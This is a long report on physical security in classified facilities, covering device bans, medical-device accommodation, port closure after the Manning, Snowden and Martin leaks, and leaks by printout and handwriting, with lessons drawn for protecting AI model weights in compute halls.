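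Compute halls such as Microsoft's have security cameras on every rack, and these may record a password or a key if a technician opens a maintenance screen in view of one. A phone ban does not prevent this, so the operator has to check what each camera can see and protect the video as carefully as the information on the screens.

In the second case, a room had very strict access controls. The manager of the people who worked there was authorized to enter only after notifying them, and then had to wait for them to open the door. The employees brought in unapproved devices and broke other information security rules. The department blamed these violations on the loss of management control.

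The SL5 draft could produce a similar situation. It limits unescorted entry, which reduces the number of potential thieves but also the number of people who can make a surprise visit. It also requires two people to be present at all times, but this helps less if both are used to breaking the phone rule. At least one inspector from outside the team should be able to enter unannounced.

The laptop case began when an employee discovered by accident that a government laptop's microphone, which the employee had believed was disabled, was recording. The purchase terms required the vendor to physically disable microphones, cameras and Bluetooth, but the vendor had not disabled this microphone. The laptop had been in the security area for over a year. A wider review at the site found more laptops with the same fault.

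Searching the employee at the door would not have solved this problem, because the laptop was supposed to be there. Compute halls also admit equipment that technicians need, such as diagnostic laptops. In a purchase contract, the supplier only promises that a microphone won't work, so site staff need to open a sample of the machines, or test each one on arrival, before relying on that promise.

### Approvals that never expire

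After removing the cameras, the site in the first case made what the department called a "cursory" walk-through of all its vault-type rooms. Staff found dozens of unauthorized or unapproved controlled articles. A careful search would probably have turned up more, especially since a recording device can look like ordinary office equipment. The department notes that even coffee pots and cups now come with Bluetooth.

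Many routine self-assessments had mainly covered whether staff marked classified documents correctly and filled in the forms for safes. A site could do well on these without anyone checking what was plugged in under the desks. The department recommended adding physical inspections for devices and having managers or security staff make random checks.

Old approvals were also a problem, because very few sites had a procedure for removing a controlled article once the reason for approving it no longer applied. One site limited approvals to a year, but its policy didn't say who was responsible for renewing them, so devices stayed indefinitely. An expiry date works only if a named person has to renew the approval or remove the device. For a compute hall, the simplest solution may be to label each device with the expiry date and its owner's name, so that any technician can see when it is overdue.

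The department also found that sites did not report phone incidents consistently. Some sites decided whether to investigate based on how long the phone had been in the area, which could be a few minutes or several hours. Others considered whether classified work had been going on nearby. Some investigators checked this independently, while others only asked the person who had brought the phone.

Asking the person is quick, and it may be reasonable when they hand in their own phone after a minute. But the answer depends on the memory and honesty of the person under investigation. How long the phone was inside is also a poor guide to the harm, since someone can photograph a compact secret in about a second.

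The bulletin attributes the unauthorized devices to several causes, including ignorance of what a device can do, poor training and willful disregard of the rules. It does not give how many devices each cause accounts for, which would matter to an AI developer because better signs would help with ignorance but do little about disregard.

### What the numbers leave out

These cases show that unapproved devices can get into classified rooms and stay there, but not how often this happens. The department doesn't give the total number of incidents, people who entered these areas or rooms that staff checked. Neither an inspector general nor the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, seems to have published a count of device violations across classified facilities.

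Without those totals, "dozens" of devices is hard to interpret. If the walk-through found 36 devices at a site with 30 vault-type rooms, the average would be more than one per room, a sign that the rule had largely failed. If the site had 600 such rooms, the searchers would have noticed no devices in at least 94 percent of them.

The count also depends on how long devices stay. A walk-through will find about 36 unapproved devices if 12 arrive each year and each remains for three years, or if 36 arrive each year and each remains for one. The first site needs to get better at removing devices and the second at keeping them out, but no one can tell from a single count which problem a site has.

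A walk-through reveals even less about phones, because their owners take them when they leave. If one employee carries a phone into a secure room for an hour every working day, that is about 250 violations a year. An inspector who arrives at a random moment in an eight-hour day has a one in eight chance of arriving while the phone is there, and still has to notice it.

A site that looks harder for incidents will report more of them and so seem worse. The department lists eight related lessons that its sites shared between 2020 and 2024, and four came from the Nevada National Security Sites. Nevada may have had more lapses than the other sites, or it may have been more willing to write about them. The rise in reported incidents across the department could also reflect closer looking or more reporting, although the spread of wireless devices makes a real increase plausible. The department believes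 unreported incidents are rising too, but it can't have counted those.

The bulletin also doesn't measure how many leaks the rules have prevented. It warns of the risk of disclosure but doesn't say whether any outsider saw the camera footage or heard a laptop's recordings. Its three incidents don't establish what share of unauthorized phones the department keeps out, which could be 99% or half.

An AI developer could collect better evidence with little extra effort by recording, for each inspection, the number of rooms and people checked, the number of devices found, and the date each device arrived, if known. Planting harmless test devices before some inspections would also let the developer estimate how likely an inspection is to detect a device.

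## Hearing aids, watches and smart glasses in secure rooms

Some employees have pacemakers, which they cannot leave in a locker as they would a phone, and others need hearing aids or insulin pumps to work safely. Many of these devices now contain microphones and radios, the same components that lead secure rooms to ban phones. US intelligence agencies handle medical devices under a separate policy, Intelligence Community Directive 124 (ICD 124), signed in April 2024. Camera glasses are a newer problem. They can photograph a screen, but the wearer may also need them to read it.

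### The duty to accommodate

The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to discriminate against employees because of a disability. Agencies must make reasonable accommodations, meaning changes that let a disabled person do the essential parts of a job, unless those changes would cause undue hardship. ODNI's *Employment of Individuals with Disabilities*, which applies the law to the intelligence agencies, defines undue hardship as significant difficulty or expense. Agencies must judge it case by case, considering the cost, their resources and the effect on operations.

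An agency can probably refuse a particular hearing aid if it would seriously compromise a room, but the agency has to consider that hearing aid first, and a flat ban on electronics doesn't allow for this. A US company running a compute hall would face a similar duty under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Before ICD 124, each agency decided in its own way whether to approve a device. *Federal Real Property* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit, looked at ten agencies that use SCIFs. Officials at seven said that differences between rooms and policies made it hard for employees to take an approved device to another agency. Those employees could miss meetings or temporary posts elsewhere, and such posts can matter for promotion.

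### What ICD 124 requires

ODNI's directive *Electronic Medical Devices* defines an electronic medical device as one that is available by prescription or over the counter, has been cleared or approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and can acquire, transmit, receive or store data. The definition excludes personal fitness devices, though an agency may still approve one as an accommodation or on a medical provider's written recommendation. Other agencies don't have to accept that approval.

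The definition works less well for consumer products with one medical function. Some smartwatches have an FDA-cleared app for heart rhythm, and some earbuds can serve as hearing aids. The FDA can regulate the medical function without regulating the rest of the product, but a facility that allows the product into a secure room lets in all of it, including any microphone.

Users need approval before bringing a device in for the first time. At least two officials review each request, one from security and one who knows about accessibility. This is better than the general SCIF rules for phones and laptops, which leave the decision to the official who certified the room. The reviewers consider the effect on the user and the mission, what the device can do, how well the room is protected, and whether other agencies have approved the same device.

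The directive doesn't prescribe technical fixes, but reviewers must consider what the agency could do to make the device acceptable. The agency must make every effort to approve the requested device before it can offer a different one that meets its security requirements. If some risk remains, the head of the agency or a delegate can accept it in writing, and must then notify any other agency that shares the room.

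A decision is due within 30 days, and sooner for urgent cases such as surgery. Approval normally lasts at least a year. A refusal must include reasons a non-specialist can understand and unclassified information that the user can show a doctor. The user may appeal once, to the agency head or a delegate from an office that took no part in the first decision, and should get an answer within 15 days.

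Someone who loses at the first stage and wins on appeal could therefore wait about six weeks. Under the directive, agencies should try to make other arrangements in the meantime. An analyst might have unclassified work, but a technician who replaces parts in a compute hall has little to do outside it, so an operator should start the review when it makes a job offer.

The user must reapply when the approval expires or the device's capabilities change. This avoids the open-ended approvals that the Department of Energy found at its sites. But a software update can add a capability without the user noticing, and the directive relies on the user to report it.

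### Its status in 2026

ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 124 in April 2026, under a notice that all the policies were under review. By July, ODNI had archived the website and stopped updating it, so the list would not show a later withdrawal. The Federation of American Scientists' own list marks ICD 125, on gender identity, as withdrawn in January 2025 but has no such note for ICD 124.

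ICD 124 has nevertheless lost some of its support. It cites a 2021 executive order on diversity and accessibility that President Trump repealed in January 2025, although it also rests on the Rehabilitation Act and other laws. The directive put the intelligence community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in charge of carrying it out. ODNI announced in its press release *First 100 Days* (2025) that it had eliminated all its diversity programs, but did not name anyone there to take over the directive.

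The procedures are probably still in force, but the work to make agencies consistent may have stalled. According to GAO, ODNI officials said in May 2024 that they planned further standards on how agencies should evaluate devices and accept each other's approvals. The duty to accommodate doesn't depend on these procedures or standards, and ODNI kept it when it reissued its disability policy after the repeal.

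### What each device can do

What a device senses, what it stores and how it transmits are better guides to its security risk than its medical purpose. The table describes typical connected models, though products vary.

| Device | Senses | Stores | Transmits by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing aid | Sound in the room | Settings and usage data | Often Bluetooth |
| Glucose monitor | Glucose under the skin | Recent readings | Bluetooth to a phone or receiver |
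| Insulin pump | Its own operation | Dose history | Often Bluetooth |
| Pacemaker | Heart rhythm | Heart events | Short-range radio to a monitor or phone |
| Breast pump | Its own operation | Session data | Bluetooth |
| Fitness tracker or smart ring | Movement and pulse | Days of readings | Bluetooth, sometimes Wi-Fi |
| Smartwatch | Movement, pulse and usually sound | Gigabytes of files | Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, sometimes cellular |
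| Camera glasses | Images and sound | Photographs and video | Bluetooth and Wi-Fi |

Hearing aids need closer review than pacemakers, even though both are medical devices. A hearing aid has a microphone that picks up sound in the room, and often a radio as well. A pacemaker senses only the wearer's heart, so its radio has nothing secret to send unless someone has altered the device.

Officials at one agency told GAO that they had found ways to reduce the risk from Bluetooth hearing aids, then had to start again when manufacturers adopted a newer version called Bluetooth Low Energy. They expected more requests now that Americans can buy hearing aids over the counter. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, allows certain Bluetooth hearing aids in its SCIFs. The official who wrote its policy on them also worked with ODNI on the medical device policy for all the agencies.

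The nuclear weapons sites have their own rules for classified areas that are not SCIFs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Medically Necessary Devices* bars from a Limited Area any medical device that can record or transmit sound or video, unless staff can disable those functions. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MedPED Overview* (2025) calls for a technical evaluation of any medical device with Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, a microphone or the ability to pair with another device. The Pantex plant's *Medically Necessary Item Allowance Procedure* extends the review to metal implants and prosthetics.

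A hearing aid can usually still amplify sound with Bluetooth disabled, but a glucose monitor can become useless, because many sensors have no screen and send their readings to a phone. Sandia treats accessories that pair with a medical device as optional if they are not medically necessary themselves, so a phone that displays glucose readings might not qualify. Some manufacturers sell a separate receiver with no camera or microphone. An operator could buy one for an employee who needs it, and would then have to assess only the sensor and the receiver.

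A site can also interfere with some medical devices. ICD 124 requires agencies to clearly mark areas where this could happen and to warn device users about them. A hall that screens everyone with metal detectors should likewise offer people with implants another kind of search.

### The Air Force and breast pumps

Air Combat Command, which runs most of the US Air Force's fighter units, changed its rules to allow breast pumps in secure facilities after a request from Captain Jennifer McNeill, an F-15E pilot. McNeill had to leave a secure facility to find a lactation room. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ACC to Allow New Mothers to Use Breast Pumps in Secure Facilities* (2021) reported that a wearable Bluetooth pump would let her stay for briefings before and after missions.

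In Air Combat Command's *Approval of Bluetooth Capable Breast Pumps in ACC SCIFs & SAPFs* (2021), the commander encouraged security officers to admit these pumps and told them to consult headquarters before refusing one. Officers who are unsure about a device can usually refuse it with little consequence for themselves, but this memo made refusing a pump more work than admitting it.

An attached policy for SCIFs required the equal opportunity office to recognize a breast pump as an accommodation and the local security official to confirm that Bluetooth was its only risky feature. The user had to sign an agreement that lasted only for the nursing period, and she could not pair the pump with a cell phone inside the room. The policy listed six pumps that security staff had reviewed, all with a nominal Bluetooth range of about ten meters or less.

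A pump with a ten-meter range can reach a phone in a locker just outside the door, and someone with a better antenna could receive its signal from farther away. But the range matters little if the pump has no microphone or camera, nobody has tampered with it, and it can't connect to a computer in the room, because it then has only pumping data to send.

Air Force Materiel Command's *Supporting Nursing Airmen in AFMC Secure Spaces* (2021) went further and told users to turn off Bluetooth if the breast pump allowed it. Users also had to submit the manufacturer's specifications before bringing a pump in. Once one of the command's SCIFs had approved a pump, all its other SCIFs had to accept it, and the same applied to its other types of secure room. Security staff had to treat the request as protected health information.

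### Trackers, watches and rings

Employees rarely need a fitness tracker for medical reasons, so the case for allowing one is based on convenience and health. The US military is interested in both. ATARC's *How to Enable the Secure Workforce of the Future* (2024), a paper by a government and industry working group, notes that a 2023 Pentagon report listed more than 20 studies and pilot programs on wearable devices.

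The Department of Defense's *Use of Wearable Devices DoD Accredited Spaces* (2016) let staff carry authorized fitness devices in and out of accredited offices every day, but it didn't cover SCIFs. A May 2021 Air Force memo for special access program facilities, which house especially restricted military programs, banned wearables with cellular service, a camera, a microphone or any recording capability. It allowed wearables limited to Bluetooth, GPS, Wi-Fi or ANT+, a radio standard common in sports equipment.

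The Air Force rule is looser than the Pentagon's 2018 memo, which, according to Defense One, excluded trackers with Wi-Fi. The Air Force relied more on securing the computers. Security staff had to check that USB, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi on the classified machines were configured so that a tracker couldn't connect automatically. Users couldn't add apps to their devices, and nobody could use a wearable in a facility with its own Wi-Fi.

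This approach suits a compute hall, where the machines hold the most valuable data and engineers can remove or disable the machines' radios. It is less useful in an office where researchers discuss training methods aloud, so the rules there should exclude microphones. The Air Force rule excludes most smartwatches because they have microphones, but it allows simple fitness trackers.

Smart rings generally belong with the simple trackers. In 2022 ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, described the Oura ring and Garmin watch as fitness devices rather than tiny smartphones. But rules based on product types can go out of date as soon as a manufacturer adds a microphone. A rule that names the banned capabilities would still work, provided someone checks new models for them.

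### Camera glasses

On January 9, 2026, the US Air Force banned smart glasses with "photo, video or artificial intelligence capabilities" for anyone in uniform. Task & Purpose's *Air Force bans smart glasses for troops in uniform* reported that the reason was operational security. Classified rooms already excluded such devices, so the ban mainly affected the rest of the base, where a wearer might check identity cards or handle medical records.

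The Air Force's ban on Meta AI glasses was a uniform rule, so it didn't cover civilians or military personnel out of uniform. DefenseScoop's *Air Force bans Meta AI glasses over OPSEC concerns* reported that the 104th Fighter Wing in Massachusetts extended the ban to both groups. The wing was switching to the F-35 stealth fighter, which has sensitive parts that anyone walking past might film. The Navy and Marine Corps left more of the decision to their commanders. The Army allowed the glasses if they met its appearance standards and its rules on personal devices.

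Dana Thayer, the wing's head of information protection, told DefenseScoop that such glasses constantly record sound and video while worn. But Meta says its glasses activate when they detect a phrase such as "Hey Meta", according to Task & Purpose. Meta's account is more plausible for video, since continuous filming would soon drain a small battery. The disagreement hardly matters for a secure room, because the wearer can start a recording at any time and a guard can't verify what the software is doing.

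The Army was also testing Meta's glasses for vehicle repair. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll described a plan to record 1,000 hours of maintenance and train an AI system to guide soldiers through the work, though he wasn't sure it would succeed. Compute hall operators could want the same help for technicians who replace parts. The footage would need the same protection as video from the hall's security cameras, so the operator should own the glasses and keep them on site.

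Personal camera glasses are harder to manage than phones because they look like ordinary eyewear and can hold prescription lenses. People can leave a phone in a locker, but someone who arrives with only one pair of prescription smart glasses may be unable to work without them. ICD 124 probably doesn't cover these glasses, since the FDA exempts ordinary prescription lenses from clearance and the camera has no medical purpose for most wearers. But some glasses on sale have built-in hearing aids, and a cleared model would meet the directive's definition.

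### Choosing between the options

An approved-device list is the quickest option for employees. One agency told GAO that its list had more than 4,000 assistive and medical devices. Another published the features that disqualify a device, such as Wi-Fi or removable storage, which also helps people choose what to buy. But a list covers models, so it can't show whether someone has altered a particular device, and staff have to keep it up to date. Staff at the entrance also need to have the list. At one agency, officials in a field office didn't know that headquarters had one.

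Disabling a device's radio stops it from sending data out of the room, but its microphone or camera can still record to internal storage, which the owner can carry out later. Switching Bluetooth off in a menu is weaker than removing the radio, because the user can switch it on again. However, few people would let a security officer open a medical device such as an insulin pump to remove its radio.

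For most people, the best way to keep camera glasses out of a secure room is to provide plain ones. Loaned reading glasses would help some visitors, but not those with astigmatism or a strong prescription. For regular staff, the operator could buy each person a plain prescription pair and keep it at the site. If 150 employees needed glasses at $150 a pair, the initial cost would be $22,500. Guards would then only have to recognize a few issued frames, which is much easier than identifying every smart model on the market. A determined insider could still tamper with a pair, so the site would need to store them securely between shifts.

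A blind employee who uses a camera to have text read aloud would lose that accommodation if the site disabled the camera or substituted plain glasses. Screen-reading software on the site's own computers may cover most of the work, with a site-owned reading device for printed labels.

Case-by-case review fits the legal duty best and can accommodate such needs, but it is slow and its results depend on the reviewer. One agency told GAO that it reviewed devices individually because it received few requests, but an office with few requests gets little practice. The Department of Energy's *Medical Device Review Worksheet* (2024) adds an annual review of approved devices at the department's headquarters sites, but users need separate approval at other sites.

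The number of reviews should be manageable for a compute hall. According to government health figures that GAO cites, 4.9 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 and 10.3 percent of those aged 50 to 64 have a disability. At those rates, a hall with 400 workers would have roughly 20 to 40 disabled employees. Many of them would not need an electronic device, but some workers without a disability would use one. An operator could approve simple devices from a list and individually review only those with a microphone, a camera or substantial storage. Neither the list nor the review would reliably detect a device that a foreign intelligence service had modified.

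## The 2010 WikiLeaks copying and the closing of data ports

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of records onto ordinary CDs, carried the discs out of a secure room, and sent the records to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The Pentagon then blocked most computers on the network Manning had used from writing to discs or removable drives.

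### How the records left the room

Manning worked in a temporary SCIF at Contingency Operating Station Hammer. Its computers were connected to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's worldwide network for information classified up to secret. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, Manning (2013) told a military court that the connection was slow, the laptops often crashed, and analysts had learned in training to keep backups. Around the turn of the year, she saved the military's incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan onto rewritable CDs. She labeled the discs and stored them in the open, where colleagues could use them too.

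On January 8, 2010, Manning carried a disc out in a uniform pocket at the end of a shift. She copied the reports onto a personal laptop and later returned the disc to the room. She then moved the reports to a camera's memory card, took the card to the United States on leave, and uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks on February 3. By her account, she carried out discs on at least six more occasions before losing access to the room in May.

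According to the U.S. Army (2011) charge sheet, the Iraq database held more than 380,000 records. Senator Susan Collins gave the other main figures, about 260,000 diplomatic cables and 90,000 intelligence reports, at a March 2011 hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012). The three figures total roughly 730,000.

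Once compressed, the incident reports from both wars fitted on one disc. A CD holds about 700 MB, so a 1 TB model would need more than 1,400 of them.

Manning mentions no search at the door on any of these trips. With the illustrative 8 percent chance of detection per exit used earlier, guards would have had about a 44 percent chance of catching at least one of seven trips. But the reports from both wars left on the first trip. A guard would also have needed to know that the disc wasn't allowed to leave, since it had a legitimate use inside.

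### Rules that nobody enforced

Captain Thomas Cherepko, the brigade's network officer, testified about the rules at a pretrial hearing. O'Brien's *Witness*, a journalist's record of the testimony, quotes him as saying that there was no technical restriction on burning a CD and that the only safeguard was "trust that a soldier would not do that". The unit needed discs to share information with the Iraqi forces it was training.

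Soldiers also weren't allowed to install software, but Manning used an unauthorized program to download files in bulk. Soldiers kept music, films and games on the secret network's shared drive. Cherepko deleted the music, but it kept coming back, and nobody was punished. According to a defense filing that O'Brien reproduces, one soldier had 500 GB of unauthorized material on a computer, about as much data as a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight. A disc probably attracts little attention in a place where people bring in music discs all the time.

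The Pentagon had already banned USB flash drives in November 2008, after malicious software spread that year from an infected drive into US military networks, including classified ones. It later allowed limited use. The ban was mainly meant to keep malicious software out, and people could still take data out on CDs. A rule against writing to any removable media would have covered both flash drives and CDs.

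Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the military had knowingly accepted this risk in Iraq so that units could move information quickly. Many agencies in the United States had closed their ports a decade or more earlier. By the time of the leak, about 40 percent of systems in the United States also had new security software, but it wasn't available in the war zone. The computers there were a mix of different systems, and each type would have needed its own installation work.

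### What the Pentagon closed

Takai and Ferguson reported in their *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011) that the Pentagon had finished disabling write access on all SIPRNet machines except about 12 percent, which kept it for operational reasons. Ferguson confirmed in oral testimony that write access was disabled on the other 88 percent.

On most machines, the security software blocked removable media. Where the Pentagon hadn't yet installed it, staff removed the disc-writing software, took out the drives or blocked external devices in the computer's settings. The exempt machines were under "strict controls", and the officials gave the example of designated kiosks where two people had to take part. The security software also reported every write on an exempt machine as it happened, along with every unauthorized attempt.

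SIPRNet had 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users. If each had one machine, the exempt 12 percent would be 48,000 to 60,000 computers, though Takai and Ferguson called them "few". If 50,000 machines each wrote one disc a week, and a reviewer spent a minute on the report for each disc, the Pentagon would need about 21 people working full time to read the reports. A compute hall might need only two or three exempt machines, so one person could check every transfer.

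Most of the exempt machines were in deployed areas, where Manning had also worked. Her brigade could have made a good case for an exemption, since it had to give discs to Iraqi forces. The two-person rule would then have been the main obstacle, and it works only if the second person checks which files go onto the disc.

The Pentagon also tried to limit how much data any one user could reach. Manning's job concerned Iraq, but she had been able to read American cables about Iceland. The State Department withdrew its cables from SIPRNet, and the Pentagon planned to issue 500,000 smart cards by the end of 2012 to help match each person's access to their role. Takai and Ferguson warned that some analysts would still need enormous amounts of data. Some AI researchers do too, so limits on access can make a theft smaller but don't replace control of the ports.

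### Edward Snowden and the administrator's exception

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programs in 2013. In an August 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General put the number of documents he removed between August 2012 and May 2013 at about 1.5 million. That figure may be too high. The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* points out that the NSA's director had admitted the agency could count only what Snowden touched or may have downloaded.

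For most of that time Snowden was a systems administrator whose job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so unusual volumes of data looked like ordinary work. *Working Thread* (2016), a post on the national security blog Emptywheel, draws on a congressional report to describe a computer with a CD drive and a USB port from which Snowden could download data without a second person present.

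The Snowden case shows why the remaining exceptions matter. An administrator is more likely than other employees to have a good reason for a working port, and may also have the rights to change the software that blocks one. The case doesn't show that closing SIPRNet's ports failed, because Snowden took the files from top-secret networks.

In spring 2013, Snowden moved to an analyst's job in another building. His new desk lacked the kind of workstation he had used for copying, so he drove about 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours. He was still able to steal files, but because few machines could be used for copying, he had to make visits that his new job didn't require. A compute hall could therefore end a person's access to an exempt machine on the day they change jobs, and ask about any visit that doesn't match a work order.

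After the leaks, the NSA began a program of 40 security measures. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven and found that the NSA had effectively or partly carried out four. The agency had introduced two-person access to its data centers and machine rooms, for example, but auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

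The NSA had also failed to effectively reduce the number of people authorized to move data with removable media. Federal Times reported that the agency had kept its lists of these people in spreadsheets that later became corrupted. Without a reliable list, a guard can't check whether someone leaving with a drive has permission to use one. The agency took more than a year to introduce the two-person rule for administrators, according to Emptywheel.

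### Harold Martin's two decades

Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked at the NSA, took classified material home for about 20 years. The FBI searched his home in August 2016. Two months later, U.S. prosecutors reported in *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) that agents had seized devices containing "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information". The seized items included computers, external hard drives, optical discs, USB sticks and six boxes of paper.

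The 50 terabytes are poor evidence of how much Martin stole, because the figure covered everything on the seized devices and officials hadn't yet reviewed the contents to see what was classified. Tucker and Kunzelman (2019), in *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for stolen documents*, reported that by the time a judge sentenced Martin to nine years in prison in July 2019, the estimate had been "revised significantly downward", according to the US attorney. They gave no new number. Prosecutors had no evidence that Martin meant to pass the material to anyone.

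The length of time Martin spent taking files is more useful evidence. According to *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, he admitted taking paper and digital files from the late 1990s until August 2016, and worked for at least seven companies over his career as a contractor. Random exit searches should work best against this sort of habit. If he carried something out once a month for 19 years, or 228 times, and guards had just a 1 percent chance of catching him each time, he would have had about a 10 percent chance of never being caught. Either he made far fewer trips, or the searches were very weak or didn't happen.

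Martin kept taking material for more than five years after the Pentagon's 2011 testimony. Prosecutors didn't explain in the detention filing how he got the digital files out, so the files may have come from machines with open ports, from exempt machines or from networks that the port closure didn't cover. Closing ports couldn't have stopped him from taking paper documents.

Guards caught none of these three people at a door. That doesn't prove exit checks are useless, because a thief caught on the first attempt is much less likely to become famous. But in Martin's case, at least, the checks had many chances to work.

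### The current US rule

The Department of Defense's *Removable Media and Mobile Devices*, part of its 2026 security training, tells staff not to download data from classified networks onto removable media. They may use flash drives only when the work requires it, and each drive must belong to the organization and have official approval. Staff must never connect personal storage devices to the organization's systems or use the organization's storage devices on their own computers.

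In a SCIF, users must declare their removable media to the local staff who track equipment. Each item needs a label with its highest classification, date of creation, contact person and control number. Labels, which Manning's discs also had, help at the exit only if guards check them against approved removals.

The Department of Defense guidance allows for local exceptions, and a training document can't show how many machines still have write access. The 12 percent figure is for March 2011 and may be very different now.

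### Ways to close a port or a drive bay

An operator can cover a port, remove it, or block it in software or firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. Locks, alarms and encryption can protect drives that have to stay removable.

| Measure | What it stops | What undoes it | What maintenance it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking storage in the operating system | Copying to a stick or disc during normal use | An administrator changing the rule, or a different operating system | Saving fault logs or loading updates from a stick |
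| Disabling the port in firmware | Use of the port under any operating system | Someone with rights to change the settings, or a replacement circuit board with factory settings | Reinstalling a failed system from a stick, and often using a keyboard |
| Removable port lock | Casual or accidental use | The key, or force | Urgent repairs, while someone fetches the key |
| Filling or removing the port | Almost all use of that port | A replacement part with a working port, or access to connectors inside the case | Any diagnosis through that port, permanently |
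| Locked drive bay | Quick removal of a drive | A shared or badly guarded key, or force | Replacing a failed drive |
| Alarm on insertion | Nothing directly, but it alerts staff | Switched-off monitoring, or staff who ignore alarms | Routine repairs, which set it off |
| Encrypted drive | Reading a drive away from its server | Access to the key or to the running server | Recovering data in another machine |

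Blocking ports in the operating system is the easiest measure to manage across thousands of machines, and it can usually allow a keyboard while refusing storage, but it is weakest against administrators. Disabling the ports in firmware adds a second barrier, provided the technicians who work at the racks don't also control the firmware password. Staff should check the settings after every repair, because a new circuit board may arrive with all its ports enabled.

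Physical port locks mostly prevent hasty or opportunistic use. Permanently blocking a port is much more secure, but it makes maintenance harder because technicians sometimes need a port to find a fault. RAND suggests filling USB ports with epoxy at its level 4. If a server's only ports are filled this way, staff may have to take the whole machine out of service for a problem they could otherwise have fixed in the rack.

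Insertion alarms are useful only if staff can tell repairs from other insertions. A hall with 20 repairs a day that involve a port would generate 7,300 alarms a year from legitimate work. Software could match each alarm to an open repair ticket for that server and pass on only those without a match. An insider could still misuse a port during a genuine repair, so a second person should watch any repair that requires opening a port.

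Encrypted drives wouldn't have stopped Manning, because the computer would have decrypted the files before writing them to the disc.

### Management ports and front drives on AI servers

AI servers usually also have a baseboard management controller, which a USB ban doesn't cover. This small separate computer inside the server lets staff restart the machine, see its screen and change its firmware settings over a network, even when the main system is off. Many controllers also let an administrator remotely attach a file to the server as though it were a USB drive. An operator who seals the USB ports therefore also needs to disable this feature or limit it to a few people.

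The controller often has its own network socket on the server, so the operator should put these sockets on a separate network that accepts connections only from a few monitored workstations. Each server needs its own password, and staff should block any management socket they don't use. Turning off remote management would remove the risk, but technicians would have to enter the hall more often, bringing tools within reach of the machines. For most halls, tightly restricted remote access is probably safer.

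Many AI servers also hold several fast drives in bays at the front. A technician can slide one out in seconds, often without switching the server off. Operators may keep copies of weights on these drives so that a server can load a model quickly. Someone who takes a drive holding the weights doesn't need a USB port or hours to copy them. One drive may contain a whole model or only fragments, depending on how the software spreads the data across drives.

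The most important protection for these drives is encryption, with the keys stored off the drive. Locked bays or rack doors add some delay, and the server can raise an alarm when a drive disappears. The alarm should go to someone outside the repair team, who can check the drive's serial number against the repair ticket.

An operator can also leave the front bays empty and load the weights over the internal network into memory each time a server starts. This leaves no front drive to steal, but servers take longer to restart after a fault and the network carries more traffic. This arrangement suits servers that run a finished model better than those that train one, because training jobs regularly save large amounts of data and may need fast storage nearby.

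## Leaks by photograph, printout and handwriting

Closing a computer's ports, as the Pentagon did after Chelsea Manning copied files to disc, doesn't stop anyone from printing a document, photographing a screen or writing down what it shows. Jack Teixeira, a US airman, carried printouts home from a classified room. Prosecutors accused Nathan Laatsch, who worked for a US intelligence agency, of carrying out handwritten notes. Engineers at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC let a former colleague photograph their screens. Linwei Ding, by contrast, took Google's AI secrets over a network, where no guard could have searched for them.

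### Jack Teixeira's printouts

Teixeira maintained computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. He had a top secret clearance because the networks carried intelligence at that level, although his job didn't require him to read it.

According to the FBI's affidavit, he first shared classified text with a group on Discord, a chat service. He became afraid of being caught copying text at work, so he took printed documents home and photographed them there. The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images, mostly about the war in Ukraine. At the earlier estimate of 4 KB of text per photograph, 40 images hold about 160 KB, less than a thousandth of what fits on one of Manning's CDs.

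The Air Force's inspector general investigated the unit separately from the criminal case, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*. The inspector general found that the unit had no controls to monitor print jobs and no rules for printed material. On night shifts, when few people were in the building, anyone on duty could print many documents without supervision.

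In September 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence, and supervisors told him to stop. They warned him again in October, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. The inspector general counted at least four security incidents that the unit failed to handle properly, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Some unit members deliberately withheld details because they thought security officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, though it found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew about the posts.

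The leak became public in April 2023, after copies had spread from Teixeira's group to larger sites, and the FBI arrested him within days. Prosecutors traced his conduct back to early 2022, more than a year before his arrest. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

### Nathan Laatsch's notepad

Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, as a civilian in 2019. He was an IT specialist with a top secret clearance and worked with the division that looks for insider threats, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia (*U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*). The following account comes from the charging papers, so it gives only the government's side.

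In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that someone had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government. An undercover agent then posed as that government's representative. Good Morning America's *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information* reported that Laatsch, the IT specialist, copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk over three days. Video from inside the building showed him writing several pages, folding them and hiding them in his clothing. The FBI arrested him in May where he had arranged to leave more records, according to Newsday's *US government employee charged with trying to give classified information*.

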